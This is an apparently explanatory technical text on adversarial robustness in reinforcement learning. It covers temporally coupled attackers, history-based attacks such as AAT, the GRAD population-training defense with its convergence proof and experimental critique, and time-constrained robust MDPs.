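A more direct test would be to take the finished coupled attacker, remove the coupling bound and continue training. The attacker would start out able to do as much damage as before, so any further drop in the agent's return would measure how much the bound had limited it. Training an ordinary uncoupled attacker for longer, or from several random starts, would show whether it eventually does as much damage as the coupled one. Liang and colleagues describe training their test attackers from scratch, which doesn't separate the effect of the bound from the quality of the search.

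Coupled attackers are still just as useful for testing. WocaR-RL prepares an agent for every perturbation within the per-step budget, including every coupled attack. Yet Liang and colleagues found that their WocaR-RL agent kept basic stability under uncoupled attack but tended to fall to one side under coupled attack. In the 2025 comparison of observation defenses, changing the attacker's training algorithm from PPO to SAC uncovered a similar weakness. Adding a coupling bound is another easy way to direct the search toward different attacks.

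### Why the attacker needs to know its last perturbation

Learned coupled attackers may also do less damage than the best possible coupled attacker. An uncoupled attacker facing a policy without memory can plan optimally from the current state, because its options are the same at every step. A coupled attacker's options depend on its last perturbation, so its best choices can be opposite in two situations with the same state.

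Suppose the gently steered robot is again exactly on its path (x = 0), with a coupling bound of 0.2. The attacker should repeat its last push, whether that was +1 or −1. If it was −1, repeating it for ten steps leaves the robot 8.0 units off its path. An attacker that sees only x cannot tell which push came last. Suppose it has learned to aim for +1 whenever x = 0 and keeps that aim for the next ten steps. If the last push was −1, it can raise the push by only 0.2 per step, to −0.8, then −0.6 and so on. The robot drifts one way and then comes back, and after ten steps it is 1.5 units from its path.

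The enlarged state, which includes the last perturbation q, solves the problem. Write W(s, q) for the lowest return the attacker can force from there. Then

W(s, q) = min over p of [r + γ · E W(s′, p)], where ‖p‖ ≤ ε and ‖p − q‖ ≤ ε̄.

Here r is the agent's reward when the attacker adds p, s′ is the next state, and E denotes the average over the possible next states. Without coupling, the corresponding equation is

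W(s) = min over p of [r + γ · E W(s′)], where ‖p‖ ≤ ε.

In the uncoupled equation, p affects only the reward and the next state. In the coupled equation, it also appears in the next W, because the current perturbation limits what the attacker can do afterwards. A good coupled attacker may therefore do less damage at one step to be in position for a more vulnerable moment, such as when the walker is standing on one leg. If the agent has a recurrent network, the state should also include its internal memory, with or without coupling.

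The attacker in the pseudocode of Liang and colleagues does not receive q as an input, so it can only approximate this planning, and their coupled attacks may be weaker than they could be. A poor search can likewise make uncoupled attacks look too weak. A reader cannot tell which error is larger by comparing the two reported returns.

### Attacks that use history: measurements from 2026

He et al. offer newer evidence on whether linking perturbations over time makes them more harmful. Their attacker, AAT (advantage-based adversarial transformer), generates each perturbation from a record of past states, actions and perturbations. It limits the size of each perturbation but has no coupling bound, so its attacks may change abruptly. The results bear on whether an attacker gains from using history, but they don't test the coupling bound.

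He and colleagues attacked agents in six Atari games, with four agents per game, each trained with a different standard algorithm. In the white-box setting, the attacker has access to the agent's network. In the black-box setting, it must prepare its attack on a substitute agent. The table gives the average score of the four agents in two of the games, computed from the paper's reported scores. FGSM (fast gradient sign method) is a one-step attack that follows the gradient for the current image. AdvRL-GAN, like PA-AD, learns from future reward.

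| Attack | Breakout, white-box | Breakout, black-box | Pong, white-box | Pong, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 396 | 395 | 20.6 | 20.6 |
| FGSM | 36 | 124 | −20.2 | 19.7 |
| PA-AD | 53 | 109 | −15.2 | −12.3 |
| AdvRL-GAN | 28 | 45 | −15.5 | −12.9 |
| AAT | 7 | 23 | −20.4 | −18.0 |

AAT has the lowest average in every column, but its lead in the white-box setting is uneven. In Pong, where the worst possible score is −21, FGSM does practically as well without using any history or foresight. Across the six games, AAT produced the lowest white-box score in 14 of the 24 pairings of a game and an agent. FGSM produced the lowest in three of the other ten, PA-AD in two, AdvRL-GAN in one, and TSGE, another attack that learns from future reward, in four. Several of these differences are tiny. One Breakout agent scored 6.42 under TSGE and 6.56 under AAT, with standard deviations of 4.2 and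 2.5. He and colleagues put their overall improvement over earlier reward-based attacks at about 3%.

The black-box results favor AAT more clearly. In Breakout, Pong and Chopper Command, it gave the lowest score in 11 of 12 pairings, often by a wide margin. AAT lowered one Chopper Command agent's score from about 3860 to 629, while the next-best attack lowered it to 1894. The black-box figures for the other three games are unreliable because they largely repeat the white-box averages and a later table contradicts them. For one Qbert agent under AAT, the main comparison gives a black-box score of 51 and the later table gives 599.

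He and colleagues also attacked Pong agents that had one of three defenses. FGSM never lowered a defended agent's score by 3 points or more, although it had severely damaged the undefended agents' scores. AAT pushed every defended agent's score below zero and was the strongest attack in 8 of 12 cases. With the 2020 penalty as the defense, AAT lowered one agent's score from 20.0 to −9.5 and PA-AD lowered it to −8.1, but PA-AD did more damage to another agent, lowering its score to −3.4 compared with −1.5 under AAT.

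These figures confirm that one-step attacks are a poor measure of robustness, especially for agents with a defense. They are much weaker evidence that correlation over time causes AAT's success, because AAT differs from its rivals in several ways, including its network, its training data and its method of estimating how much harm a perturbation will do. The tables report the agents' scores but not how strongly successive perturbations correlate. PA-AD may also have performed below its best, since two of the undefended Pong agents still averaged about −10 against it, although its designers had reported the minimum score of −21 in that game.

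A smaller experiment by He and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of history. They varied how many past steps AAT could use while attacking an agent that controls the one-legged Hopper from images. AAT uses three windows of past steps, and the table orders the settings by the length of the longest window.

| Window lengths, in steps | Hopper's score under attack |
|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 583 |
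| 2, 4, 8 | 630 |
| 5, 10, 15 | 236 |
| 8, 12, 16 | 209 |
| 5, 10, 20 | 118 |
| 8, 16, 32 | 109 |

Apart from the first two rows, a longer history always went with a stronger attack, and the difference between 8 steps and 20 is large. He and colleagues attribute such gains to perturbations that fit together over time, and PA-AD's weaker results to its considering only the current state. But if an uncoupled attacker has access to the full state and the agent has no memory, the current state already contains all the attacker needs. History may have helped for other reasons: a few images don't show everything about a moving body, and AAT learns by imitating recorded attacks, which is easier when its input includes the start of the recorded attack. The experiment shows that this attacker uses history well, but it doesn't rule out that an attacker without history could do equal damage, or establish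 that slowly changing perturbations are the most harmful.

### The cost of preparing for too much

Coupling can't lower a fixed policy's true worst-case return, but it can change which policy is best. As the drifting robot example shows, preparing for instant reversals can make an agent too cautious.

Suppose the policy can steer by any amount u, so that x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + w_t, and the aim is to keep the largest possible drift small. A policy that sets u_t = −x_t cancels the current drift and leaves only the new push, so the drift is never more than 1. If pushes may take any value between −1 and 1 at every step, no policy can guarantee a smaller drift, because the policy must steer before the push, which may go either way.

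Another policy predicts that the last push will repeat. It computes that push from the robot's last movement and cancels it in advance, with u_t = −x_t − w_{t−1}. The remaining drift is the change in the push, w_t − w_{t−1}.

| Policy | Largest drift, uncoupled pushes | Largest drift, changes of at most 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancels the current drift | 1 | 1 |
| Also cancels the last push | 2 | 0.2 |

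(The figures leave out the first step, when there is no last push to cancel.) A designer who prepares for every uncoupled push will choose the policy that only cancels the drift. If real pushes change by at most 0.2 per step, a robot with that policy can stray five times as far as necessary, because it ignores the last push to guard against reversals that never happen. But relying on the coupling bound is risky, because if the wind does reverse in one step, a robot that also cancels the last push strays twice as far as one that cancels only the drift.

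In the tests, the WocaR-RL policy does worse under a coupled attacker than under an uncoupled one. Only an incomplete search by the uncoupled attacker can explain this. Over-caution cannot, because the policy is equally cautious in both cases, though it can explain why another policy would do better under coupled attack.

Xu and colleagues estimate safety cost with a pessimistic critic like the one in WocaR-RL, which allows for every false observation within ε of the true state, regardless of the last perturbation. If the critic is accurate, its estimate covers every coupled attack within that budget, because coupled attacks are a subset of the attacks it allows for. But the estimate also includes the safety cost of sudden reversals in the perturbation, which a coupled attacker could not carry out. An agent that must keep the estimate below a safety limit may therefore give up reward to prevent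 accidents that a coupled attacker could not cause.

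## GRAD: training against a growing population of attackers

An agent that trains against coupled attackers meets only perturbations that satisfy both limits, so it need not guard against instant reversals. Alternating training, as in RARL and ATLA, can use a coupled attacker without other changes. But it can cycle, as in the bracing game, because each player adapts to its latest opponent and may lose what it learned against earlier ones. Liang and colleagues designed GRAD (game-theoretic response approach for adversarial defense) to avoid this cycling by storing every agent and attacker it trains. The method dates from 2023, and the final version appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2024.

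### Double oracle and PSRO

GRAD builds on the double oracle algorithm, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum proposed in 2003 for games with too many strategies to list. Each player starts with a single strategy and has an oracle, which is any procedure that returns a best response. The algorithm computes an equilibrium of the small game between the stored strategies, finds each player's best response to the other's equilibrium mixture, and stores both responses. It repeats these steps until neither response is an improvement.

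Storing strategies ends the cycle in the bracing game. The walker starts by bracing left and the attacker by pushing from the left, which gives a return of 4000. The walker can't improve on this, but the attacker's best response is to push from the right, which lowers the return to 2000. With both pushes stored, the attacker always pushes from the right, and the walker's best response is to brace right. Alternating training would now discard bracing left, and the cycle would continue. Double oracle keeps both ways of bracing, finds the equilibrium in which the walker braces left with probability 0.6, and stops at a return of 2800.

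This game is so small that the algorithm ends up storing every strategy. In larger games the hope is that an equilibrium needs only a few strategies and that the algorithm finds them early.

For a robot, a strategy is a policy, and nobody can compute an exact best response. Lanctot and colleagues adapted double oracle to this case in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Their method, Policy Space Response Oracles (PSRO), approximates best responses with reinforcement learning. It treats the fixed opponents as part of the environment, as ATLA later did, and estimates the payoffs from simulated games.

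PSRO includes a form of alternating training as a special case. If the mixture always puts all its weight on the newest opponent, each player responds only to the other's latest policy. RARL and ATLA come close to this, although they train each player for only a limited number of iterations before switching.

### One round of GRAD

GRAD applies PSRO to a game between the agent and a coupled attacker. For attacks on observations, the attacker is the coupled version of PA-AD. Each round, or epoch, has five steps.

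1. GRAD plays every stored agent against every stored attacker and records the average returns in a payoff matrix.
2. It computes an equilibrium of this matrix, which gives a mixture σ_a over the stored agents and a mixture σ_v over the stored attackers.
3. It trains a new agent. At each training iteration it draws an attacker from σ_v, holds that attacker fixed, and updates the agent using episodes played against it.
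4. It trains a new attacker in the same way against agents drawn from σ_a, with the negative of the agent's reward as the attacker's reward.
5. It stores both new policies, plays the missing pairings, and computes new mixtures.

The new agent's training data depend on the attack. Under an observation attack, the data contain the false readings. Under an action attack, the readings are true, but the data record the commands the agent chose rather than those the motors executed, so the attack looks to the agent like a change in the physics.

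Suppose two agents and two attackers are in store, with these returns:

| | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | 3000 | 1000 |
| **Agent 2** | 2000 | 2500 |

If agent 1 plays with probability p and agent 2 plays otherwise, the expected return is 3000p + 2000(1 − p) against attacker 1 and 1000p + 2500(1 − p) against attacker 2. The first expression rises with p and the second falls, so the lower of the two is highest where they are equal, at p = 0.2, which gives a return of 2200 against either attacker. The best single policy, agent 2, guarantees only 2000. The same calculation for the attackers gives attacker 1 a probability of 0.6.

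The next agent therefore trains against attacker 1 in about 60% of its iterations and attacker 2 in the rest. Suppose it learns to earn 2400 against the first and 2600 against the second, an average of 2480. Meanwhile, the next attacker trains against agent 1 a fifth of the time and agent 2 otherwise. If it limits them to 1500 and 1800, their mixture earns an average of 1740, which is below 2200 because that guarantee covered only the two stored attackers.

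GRAD then has to play only the new agent against the new attacker. With 1900 as the result, the matrix becomes:

| | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 | Attacker 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | 3000 | 1000 | 1500 |
| **Agent 2** | 2000 | 2500 | 1800 |
| **Agent 3** | 2400 | 2600 | 1900 |

The equilibrium is now agent 3 against attacker 3, because no stored attacker does more damage to agent 3 and no stored agent does better against attacker 3. The equilibrium return has dropped from 2200 to 1900 even though the agents have improved. The earlier figure was too optimistic because it did not account for the new attacker. A falling equilibrium return during training therefore does not mean that the defense is getting worse.

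### Deploying a mixture

GRAD returns the two mixtures, so the trained defense is generally a set of policies with a probability for each. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) describe playing such a mixture by drawing one policy at the start of each game and keeping it to the end. Averaging the motor commands of two walking policies would instead produce a different policy, which would perform badly if their strides were out of step.

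A mixture guarantees an average return over many episodes, not the return of each one. In the two-by-two example, an episode that pairs agent 1 with attacker 2 still earns 1000. The guarantee also requires that the attacker not know which policy is running. An attacker who did know would hold agent 1 to 1000 and agent 2 to 2000, so the mixture would average 0.2 × 1000 + 0.8 × 2000 = 1800, which is worse than always running agent 2. A designer who can't keep the draw secret, or who must install one fixed policy, should choose the policy whose row has the highest minimum.

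GRAD's draw of an agent is not fully hidden from a PA-AD attacker. PA-AD's actor needs the weights of the policy under attack, and in the pseudocode it appears to attack whichever agent GRAD has drawn. The payoff matrix takes this into account. But PA-AD's director, which picks the target action, receives only the state. A director that also received the identity of the drawn agent could do more damage.

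### The convergence proof

Liang and colleagues prove that GRAD ends at an approximate Nash equilibrium if episodes have a limited length, the set of actions is finite, and each newly trained policy is close to a best response. At this equilibrium, neither player can gain δ or more by changing only its own strategy, where δ is the tolerance of the approximation.

The proof uses a quantity called exploitability, which is the total that the two players could gain by switching to best responses. GRAD can only estimate it from the responses it has trained, π′_a for the agent and π′_v for the attacker:

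ê = J(π′_a, σ_v) − J(σ_a, π′_v).

In the example, ê = 2480 − 1740 = 740. The gap might be larger with perfect responses. If each trained response comes within δ/4 of the best possible, the true exploitability exceeds ê by at most δ/2. Once ê falls below δ/2, the true exploitability is below δ, so GRAD can stop.

GRAD must eventually reach this point. Let V be the equilibrium return of the stored game. A stored agent cannot earn more than V against σ_v, and a stored attacker cannot reduce σ_a's return below V. If both new policies repeat old ones, ê is therefore at most V − V = 0, and GRAD stops. Otherwise, the epoch adds at least one new policy to the store. With finitely many actions and steps, only finitely many deterministic policies exist, so the process must end. In the worst case, it ends after storing them all, when the payoff matrix describes the whole game.

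This argument doesn't depend on the coupling bound, which only determines the set of possible attacker policies. The same proof therefore covers uncoupled attackers and any other limit a designer might choose.

### What the proof leaves out

The robots in the experiments have infinitely many possible policies, because a motor command can be any number in a range. Rounding the commands to a finite set of values would make the proof technically apply, but the result would have little practical value because there would still be too many possibilities. With ten levels for each of the walker's six motors, there are a million possible actions per step and 10^6000 possible action sequences in an episode of 1000 steps.

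*Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* (2020) fills part of this gap by proving that, in games with continuous payoffs, double oracle reaches an approximate equilibrium after finitely many iterations, although an exact one may take infinitely many. The speed of convergence remained an open problem. Payoffs for walking robots may also not be continuous, since a tiny change in a policy can decide whether the robot falls.

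A second gap is that nothing guarantees PPO will train responses to within δ/4 of the best response, which is the tolerance the proof allows. The error is hard to detect because weak training makes ê smaller. In the example, if the new agent had reached only 2210 and the new attacker had held the mixture to 2190, ê would have been 20. GRAD might then have stopped even though an attacker existed that could hold the mixture to 1740.

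The proof also gives no useful limit on the running time. In *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2024), the second of whom also helped design GRAD, show that double oracle can need exponentially many iterations. In one of their games, two players each pick a number, and the higher number wins one point, or two points if it is higher by exactly one. The best response to any mixture is at most one more than the largest number in it, so double oracle climbs by at most one number per iteration, while the equilibrium is for both players to pick the largest number available. Players can spell out their numbers in binary, one digit per move, so a game of k moves offers 2^k numbers. With a random start, double oracle needs a number of iterations proportional to 2^k, which for 20 moves is on the order of a million.

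These games are artificial, and Zhang and Sandholm say that double oracle usually converges in practice within tens or hundreds of iterations, even in very large games. GRAD's training budget may not allow that many. If each response took a million simulated steps, the 10 million steps that Liang and colleagues used for the walker would be enough for five epochs.

Stopping early matters because robustness may not improve steadily during training. A new agent may beat every stored attacker and still fail badly against one that GRAD has not yet found. The next mixture may rely on that agent and so have a lower true worst-case return than the previous mixture. The proof therefore gives little information about how robust an agent is after a few epochs, and the case for GRAD depends on its measured returns.

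### How Liang and colleagues tested it

The tests use five simulated robots in MuJoCo: Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant, and Humanoid, the most complex of the five. Agents and attackers learn with PPO and use the small recurrent network described earlier. Liang and colleagues trained attackers from scratch against each finished agent and reported the agent's average return over 100 episodes against the strongest attacker. They trained each agent with ten random seeds and reported the median.

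Training fresh attackers makes the evaluation fairer, because a GRAD agent has already faced every attacker in GRAD's own store and testing it against them would overstate its robustness. Reporting the median seed instead of the best one also guards against lucky runs. However, the published spreads measure variation between episodes, not how much the result depends on the seed.

For attacks on observations, Liang and colleagues compare GRAD with WocaR-PPO (the version of WocaR-RL that uses PPO), PA-ATLA-PPO, and PA-ATLA-PPO*, which trains in alternation with a coupled PA-AD attacker. For attacks on actions, the baselines are PR-MDP, NR-MDP and WocaR-PPO. For mixed attacks, they built Mixed-ATLA, which trains in alternation with the coupled mixed attacker. The table shows GRAD's lead over the strongest baseline where they quantify it.

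| Attack on | Rival trained on the same coupled attacker | Lead under uncoupled attack | Lead under coupled attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | PA-ATLA-PPO* | no figure | 45% on average |
| Actions | none | 17% on Humanoid | 40% on Humanoid |
| Both | Mixed-ATLA | over 20% on Humanoid | at least 10%, and 30% on several robots |

GRAD's natural return, measured without an attacker, was comparable to that of the other methods, so its robustness did not visibly reduce normal performance. It also still outperformed them under attack when Liang and colleagues varied the per-step budget on Hopper and Humanoid. In another test, a random command replaced the agent's own with a probability of up to 20%. GRAD did better than PR-MDP and NR-MDP across this range without having trained on such noise, although random noise is an easier test than a learned attacker.

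GRAD's leads under uncoupled attack are harder to explain than its others, because its attackers obeyed the coupling bound throughout training. An agent that relies on slow changes should do badly when a perturbation suddenly reverses, as the drifting robot did when its policy cancelled the last push in advance. Either GRAD's agents learned a more general kind of stability, or the uncoupled test attackers made little use of quick reversals. The returns do not distinguish between these explanations, but a record of the perturbations in each test would.

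### The results with published numbers

Liang and colleagues present most of their main results as bar charts, but they give exact returns for two smaller tests. The first test covers observation attacks by the attacker whose coupling bound applies to the mean of its last ten perturbations.

| Agent | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA-ATLA-PPO | 2334 | 2137 | 3669 | 2689 | 1573 |
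| WocaR-PPO | 2256 | 2619 | 4228 | 3229 | 2017 |
| GRAD | 2869 | 3134 | 4439 | 3617 | 2736 |
| GRAD's lead over the better rival | 23% | 20% | 5% | 12% | 36% |

GRAD ranks first on every robot, with an average lead of 19%. That is less than half the 45% reported for the basic coupled attack. Either this variant is a weaker test of the older defenses or the 45% figure depends heavily on one or two robots. The table omits PA-ATLA-PPO*, the baseline whose training is most similar to GRAD's.

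On HalfCheetah the lead is 211 points, and the standard deviation of returns across episodes is about 285 for both GRAD and WocaR-PPO. If these averages also come from 100 episodes, each is accurate to within about 30 points, so the difference between these two particular agents is probably real. A second pair of training runs could still give a different order.

In the second test, Liang and colleagues used no attacker and instead altered one physical parameter of each robot's body. They compared GRAD with robust natural actor-critic (RNAC), which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2023 to prepare agents for errors in the simulator. DS and IPM are two ways of defining these errors. Each cell gives the return with the normal body, then with the altered one.

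| Altered parameter | RNAC (DS) | RNAC (IPM) | GRAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, leg-joint stiffness | 3502 → 2359 | 3254 → 2289 | 3482 → 2692 |
| Walker2d, foot-joint stiffness | 4322 → 4078 | 4248 → 4129 | 4359 → 4204 |
| HalfCheetah, range of the back actuator | 5524 → 768 | 5569 → 1143 | 6047 → 1369 |

Only the Hopper result clearly favors GRAD. GRAD kept 77% of its normal return there, while the two RNAC agents kept 67% and 70%. On Walker2d, GRAD's lead of 75 points is within the spread of the returns, and the IPM agent lost a smaller share of its return. On HalfCheetah, GRAD had the highest score but lost more than three quarters of its return, and part of its lead comes from its higher normal return.

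These changes, such as a stiffer joint, stay constant for the whole episode, so the table gives no evidence about physics that drift while the robot is moving.

### Is it the population or the extra training?

Unlike WocaR-PPO and the original PA-ATLA-PPO, GRAD trains against coupled attackers and keeps a population of them. If GRAD outperforms either method in a test of coupled attacks, the coupled training alone could explain the lead, since an agent trained against such attacks should do better when tested on them.

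PA-ATLA-PPO* trains against the coupled attacker but keeps no population, so it helps separate the effect of exposure to coupled attacks from that of the population. GRAD leads the strongest of its rivals, which include PA-ATLA-PPO*, by 45% on average. It therefore leads PA-ATLA-PPO* by at least that much, and exposure to coupled attacks cannot fully explain the advantage. Mixed-ATLA provides the same check for mixed attacks, where GRAD's smallest lead is 10%.

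The results for action attacks lack such a control. None of the three other methods trained under the limits used in the test, so GRAD's 40% lead on Humanoid could come entirely from its training against this kind of attack. An ATLA agent trained against the coupled action attacker would have been a better comparison.

Even where a control exists, the amount of training differs. GRAD trained for 10 million steps on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah and for 20 million on Ant and Humanoid. The ATLA agents trained for 2 million or 10 million steps, depending on the difficulty of the task. If they trained for 2 million steps on the three simpler robots and 10 million on the other two, GRAD trained for five times as many steps on the simpler robots and twice as many on the others.

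GRAD's extra training steps probably explain some of its lead, but it is hard to guess how much. GRAD divides its steps among all the agents and attackers in its population, so its final agent may have had no more training than an ATLA agent. On the other hand, ATLA agents may have still been improving when their training ended. Liang and colleagues themselves attribute part of ATLA's weakness to the small number of iterations each player gets per round, which a longer run could correct without a population.

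To test whether GRAD needs its stored population, one could run it twice for the same number of steps, once with the equilibrium mixture and once with all the weight on the newest opponent. The second version is the special case of PSRO that resembles alternating training. If it did equally well, the stored population would be unnecessary.

Tuning differed less between the methods. GRAD needed too much compute for a full search, so Liang and colleagues chose its settings with a small search on Inverted Pendulum, a far simpler task. They could probably have improved GRAD by tuning it on the robots.

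The choice of test attackers is more open to doubt, because they were trained with PPO, as were the attackers GRAD's agents learned to resist. In the 2025 comparison of observation defenses, SAC attackers exposed a weakness, so testing GRAD's agents against SAC attackers would also be useful.

### Cost and later work

Training GRAD on a single V100, an Nvidia data-center chip from 2017, takes about 20 hours for each of the three simpler robots and about 40 hours each for Ant and Humanoid. The times are about the same for attacks on observations and attacks on actions. This is manageable for someone who needs one robust agent, but a researcher who trains ten seeds on all five robots needs about 1400 hours for one kind of attack, not counting rival methods. That may be one reason why no independent group appears to have published a rerun of GRAD. Xu and colleagues built on its definition of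 a coupled attack, but their work does not confirm the returns reported for GRAD.

Liang and colleagues list the several rounds of training as a limitation and suggest parallel versions of PSRO as a remedy. *Pipeline PSRO* (2020) trains several responses at the same time and still guarantees convergence to an approximate equilibrium. It outperformed earlier PSRO variants on random matrix games and a small form of poker. Parallel training takes less time, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the total computation. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) aims to reduce that computation by training responses on shared experience.

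The population approach is also still used outside robotics. In *COvolve* (2026), large language models write both the policies and the environments that challenge them, and PSRO determines how to mix the stored policies. However, *DiffFP* (2025), which presents a method for learning competitive behavior in continuous control, describes earlier population methods as resource-intensive and sensitive to how the adversary is tuned, with diminishing returns as the population grows. GRAD's return under attack after each epoch would show when a larger population starts to help less against temporally coupled attacks.

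The most serious challenge to GRAD's design comes from Rudolph and colleagues, who asked whether methods based on double oracle and similar algorithms do better than ordinary policy gradient methods such as PPO, in which both players keep learning against each other's current policy. Researchers had long assumed that the double oracle family does better, because this kind of self-play can cycle. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that earlier comparisons had used poorly tuned versions of PPO. In particular, games with hidden information seem to need a much stronger bonus for random behavior than single-agent tasks do, and this bonus also dampens the cycling.

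The study tested seven algorithms, including PSRO and PPO, on five games: a version of liar's dice and four versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players cannot see all of each other's moves. It took about 7000 training runs and 345,000 hours of processor time. The researchers could compute exploitability exactly in these games, so they knew each policy's worst case without having to train opponents to estimate it. PSRO and the other specialized methods did not outperform ordinary ones such as PPO.

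This result weakens one of the reasons for building GRAD on PSRO. Liang and colleagues wrote in their appendix that policy gradient methods often do worse than some specialized methods on small games, though they called them promising for large ones. The new result does not apply directly to robots, because board and dice games have a few discrete moves, while a walker makes a thousand continuous adjustments per episode. Still, it suggests testing a simpler alternative that Liang and colleagues did not try, which is PA-ATLA-PPO* with a stronger bonus for randomness and as many training steps as GRAD. If that agent matched GRAD under coupled attack, a designer could drop the payoff matrix and the stored policies and deploy a single network.

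## Robustness to physics that drift: time-constrained robust MDPs

GRAD's attackers falsify a robot's readings or alter its motor commands, but the robot's mass and the floor's friction stay the same. On a real machine these quantities can change too, often slowly, as when a rod stretches with wear. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) limits how much the physics can change in one step, much as the coupling bound does for a perturbation. Older robust MDP theory usually lets the physics change abruptly at every step.

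### A pendulum whose mass and length can jump

Suppose an agent has to swing a pendulum upright and knows only that its mass is between 1 and 2 kg and its rod between 0.5 and 1 m long. Each combination of mass and length gives a transition rule P, and together these rules form the uncertainty set. A robust MDP asks for the policy with the best guaranteed return,

max over π of min over P of J(π, P),

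where J(π, P) is the expected discounted return of policy π under the rule P.

The standard method, robust value iteration, starts with an estimate v₀(s) = 0 for every state and repeats the robust Bellman update:

v_{n+1}(s) = max over a of min over p of [r(s, a) + γ · E vₙ(s′)].

Here p ranges over the transition probabilities that the set allows for this state and action, and E is the average over next states s′ drawn from p. The estimate v₁ is the reward the agent can guarantee over one step, v₂ is the reward it can guarantee over two steps, and so on.

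The update takes the minimum separately for each state and action, so the attacker can make the pendulum heavy in a state where the agent is lifting it and light in the next state, where extra weight would help. This is legitimate only if the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning that a choice in one place doesn't restrict the choices elsewhere. An (s, a)-rectangular set is a Cartesian product with one factor for each state-action pair, while an s-rectangular set has one factor for each state. In *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Ou and Bi (2024) explain that with an (s, a)-rectangular set the attacker sees the agent's action before picking the transition probabilities, whereas with an s-rectangular set it must commit beforehand, which generally leads to less cautious policies.

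### What rectangularity buys and what it costs

With an (s, a)-rectangular set, the agent can solve the problem one step at a time, and some optimal policy needs neither memory nor randomness. Grand-Clément (2026) proves in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that, for such sets, if the agent's policy depends only on the current state, an attacker who can change the transition probabilities during the episode does no more damage than one who fixes them in advance for every state and action. The attacker who fixes them can still assign a different mass to each state, so the mass can jump whenever the pendulum moves.

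A real pendulum has the same mass in every state, so the set of real pendulums is not rectangular. Using the robust Bellman update enlarges this set to include impossible pendulums whose mass changes from state to state. The resulting policy performs worse because it also guards against them.

It also gives up the benefit of learning during the episode. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One leads to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth 0, but the agent doesn't know which is which. If the outcomes stay fixed, the agent can guess once, observe the result and choose correctly from then on. With γ = 0.99, this guarantees a return of about 49. If the attacker can swap the outcomes at every visit, the agent can only keep guessing, and the guarantee drops to about 25. Slowly drifting physics lie between these cases, because what the agent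 learned a moment ago is still nearly right.

### Why coupled physics are hard to solve

Without rectangularity, even finding the worst-case return of one fixed policy is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. Ou and Bi credit the first hardness proofs for non-rectangular problems to Bagnell and colleagues in 2001 and Wiesemann and colleagues in 2013.

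Grand-Clément presents a proof that the worst-case return is hard to compute when the attacker's choices are coupled across the nodes of a network. The agent has no choices and earns 1 each time it visits the starting node, so the attacker tries to keep it away for as long as possible. The attacker sets the probability of moving along each link, but the probabilities of entering any given node must add up to 1, so using a link in one place restricts the attacker's choices elsewhere. The longest possible absence is a tour that visits every other node exactly once before it returns. Computing the worst-case return would therefore reveal whether the network has such a tour, which is the NP-complete Hamiltonian cycle problem.

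Researchers have looked for coupled sets that avoid this difficulty. In 2012 Mannor and colleagues let the system deviate from its normal behavior only a limited number of times. If the agent can see the deviations, the state can include how many remain, and the problem can again be solved step by step. They later generalized the idea to k-rectangular sets, in which the choices already made can restrict the remaining ones in at most k different ways.

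In the factor models that Goyal and Grand-Clément proposed in 2018, every transition probability is a fixed mixture of a few underlying distributions, and the attacker chooses those distributions. Since many states share them, the attacker can't choose each state's transitions separately. Yet Grand-Clément shows that if the reward doesn't depend on the next state, this coupling has no effect on caution, because a policy that uses only the current state has the same worst-case return as it would if the attacker chose separately for every state and action. If the reward may depend on the next state, as the walker's reward for forward movement does, the problem can be NP-hard with just one factor.

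In *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) identified another exception, sets that limit deviations by an Lp norm (a family of size measures that includes ordinary Euclidean length). They decompose such a set into infinitely many rectangular ones, and use this structure to build what they describe as the first algorithms for evaluating a policy on a non-rectangular set. Their method clearly outperformed brute-force search. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) extends the theory to long-run average reward. It notes that parameters shared between states naturally produce non-rectangular sets, for which Bellman-type equations typically fail.

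These models restrict how the transitions in one state relate to those in another, or how often they deviate, but not how far the physics can move from one step to the next. Another of Grand-Clément's examples shows why that distance matters. A system with two states gives a reward of 1 whenever it stays in the same state, and the attacker sets the probability λ that the next state is the first one, whatever the current state. By alternating between λ = 0 and λ = 1, the attacker makes the system switch at every step, so the return is 0. If λ must stay constant, the attacker's best choice is close to 1/2, and with γ = 0.99 the return is about 50 out of a possible 100.

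### How the drift bound restores a step-by-step solution

Zouitine and colleagues describe the physics by a parameter vector ψ, such as the pendulum's mass and length, which can take values in a set Ψ. A time-constrained robust MDP (TC-RMDP) adds the condition

‖ψ_{t+1} − ψ_t‖ ≤ L for every step t,

where L is the drift bound. With L = 0 the physics stay constant, and once L is as large as the greatest distance within Ψ, they can jump freely.

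The attacker's options now depend on the previous physics, so the state s alone no longer determines what can happen next. Zouitine and colleagues therefore use the pair (s, ψ) as the state. The attacker chooses a change b of size at most L, and the physics become ψ + b. This is the same device as adding the last perturbation to a coupled attacker's state, except that here the agent also sees the addition. The time-constrained Bellman update is

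v_{n+1}(s, ψ) = max over π of min over b of E[r(s, a) + γ · vₙ(s′, ψ + b)],

where π gives the probabilities of the agent's actions at (s, ψ), and the next state s′ follows the physics ψ + b. As written, b can carry the physics outside Ψ, so near the edge the attacker should choose only among changes that stay inside.

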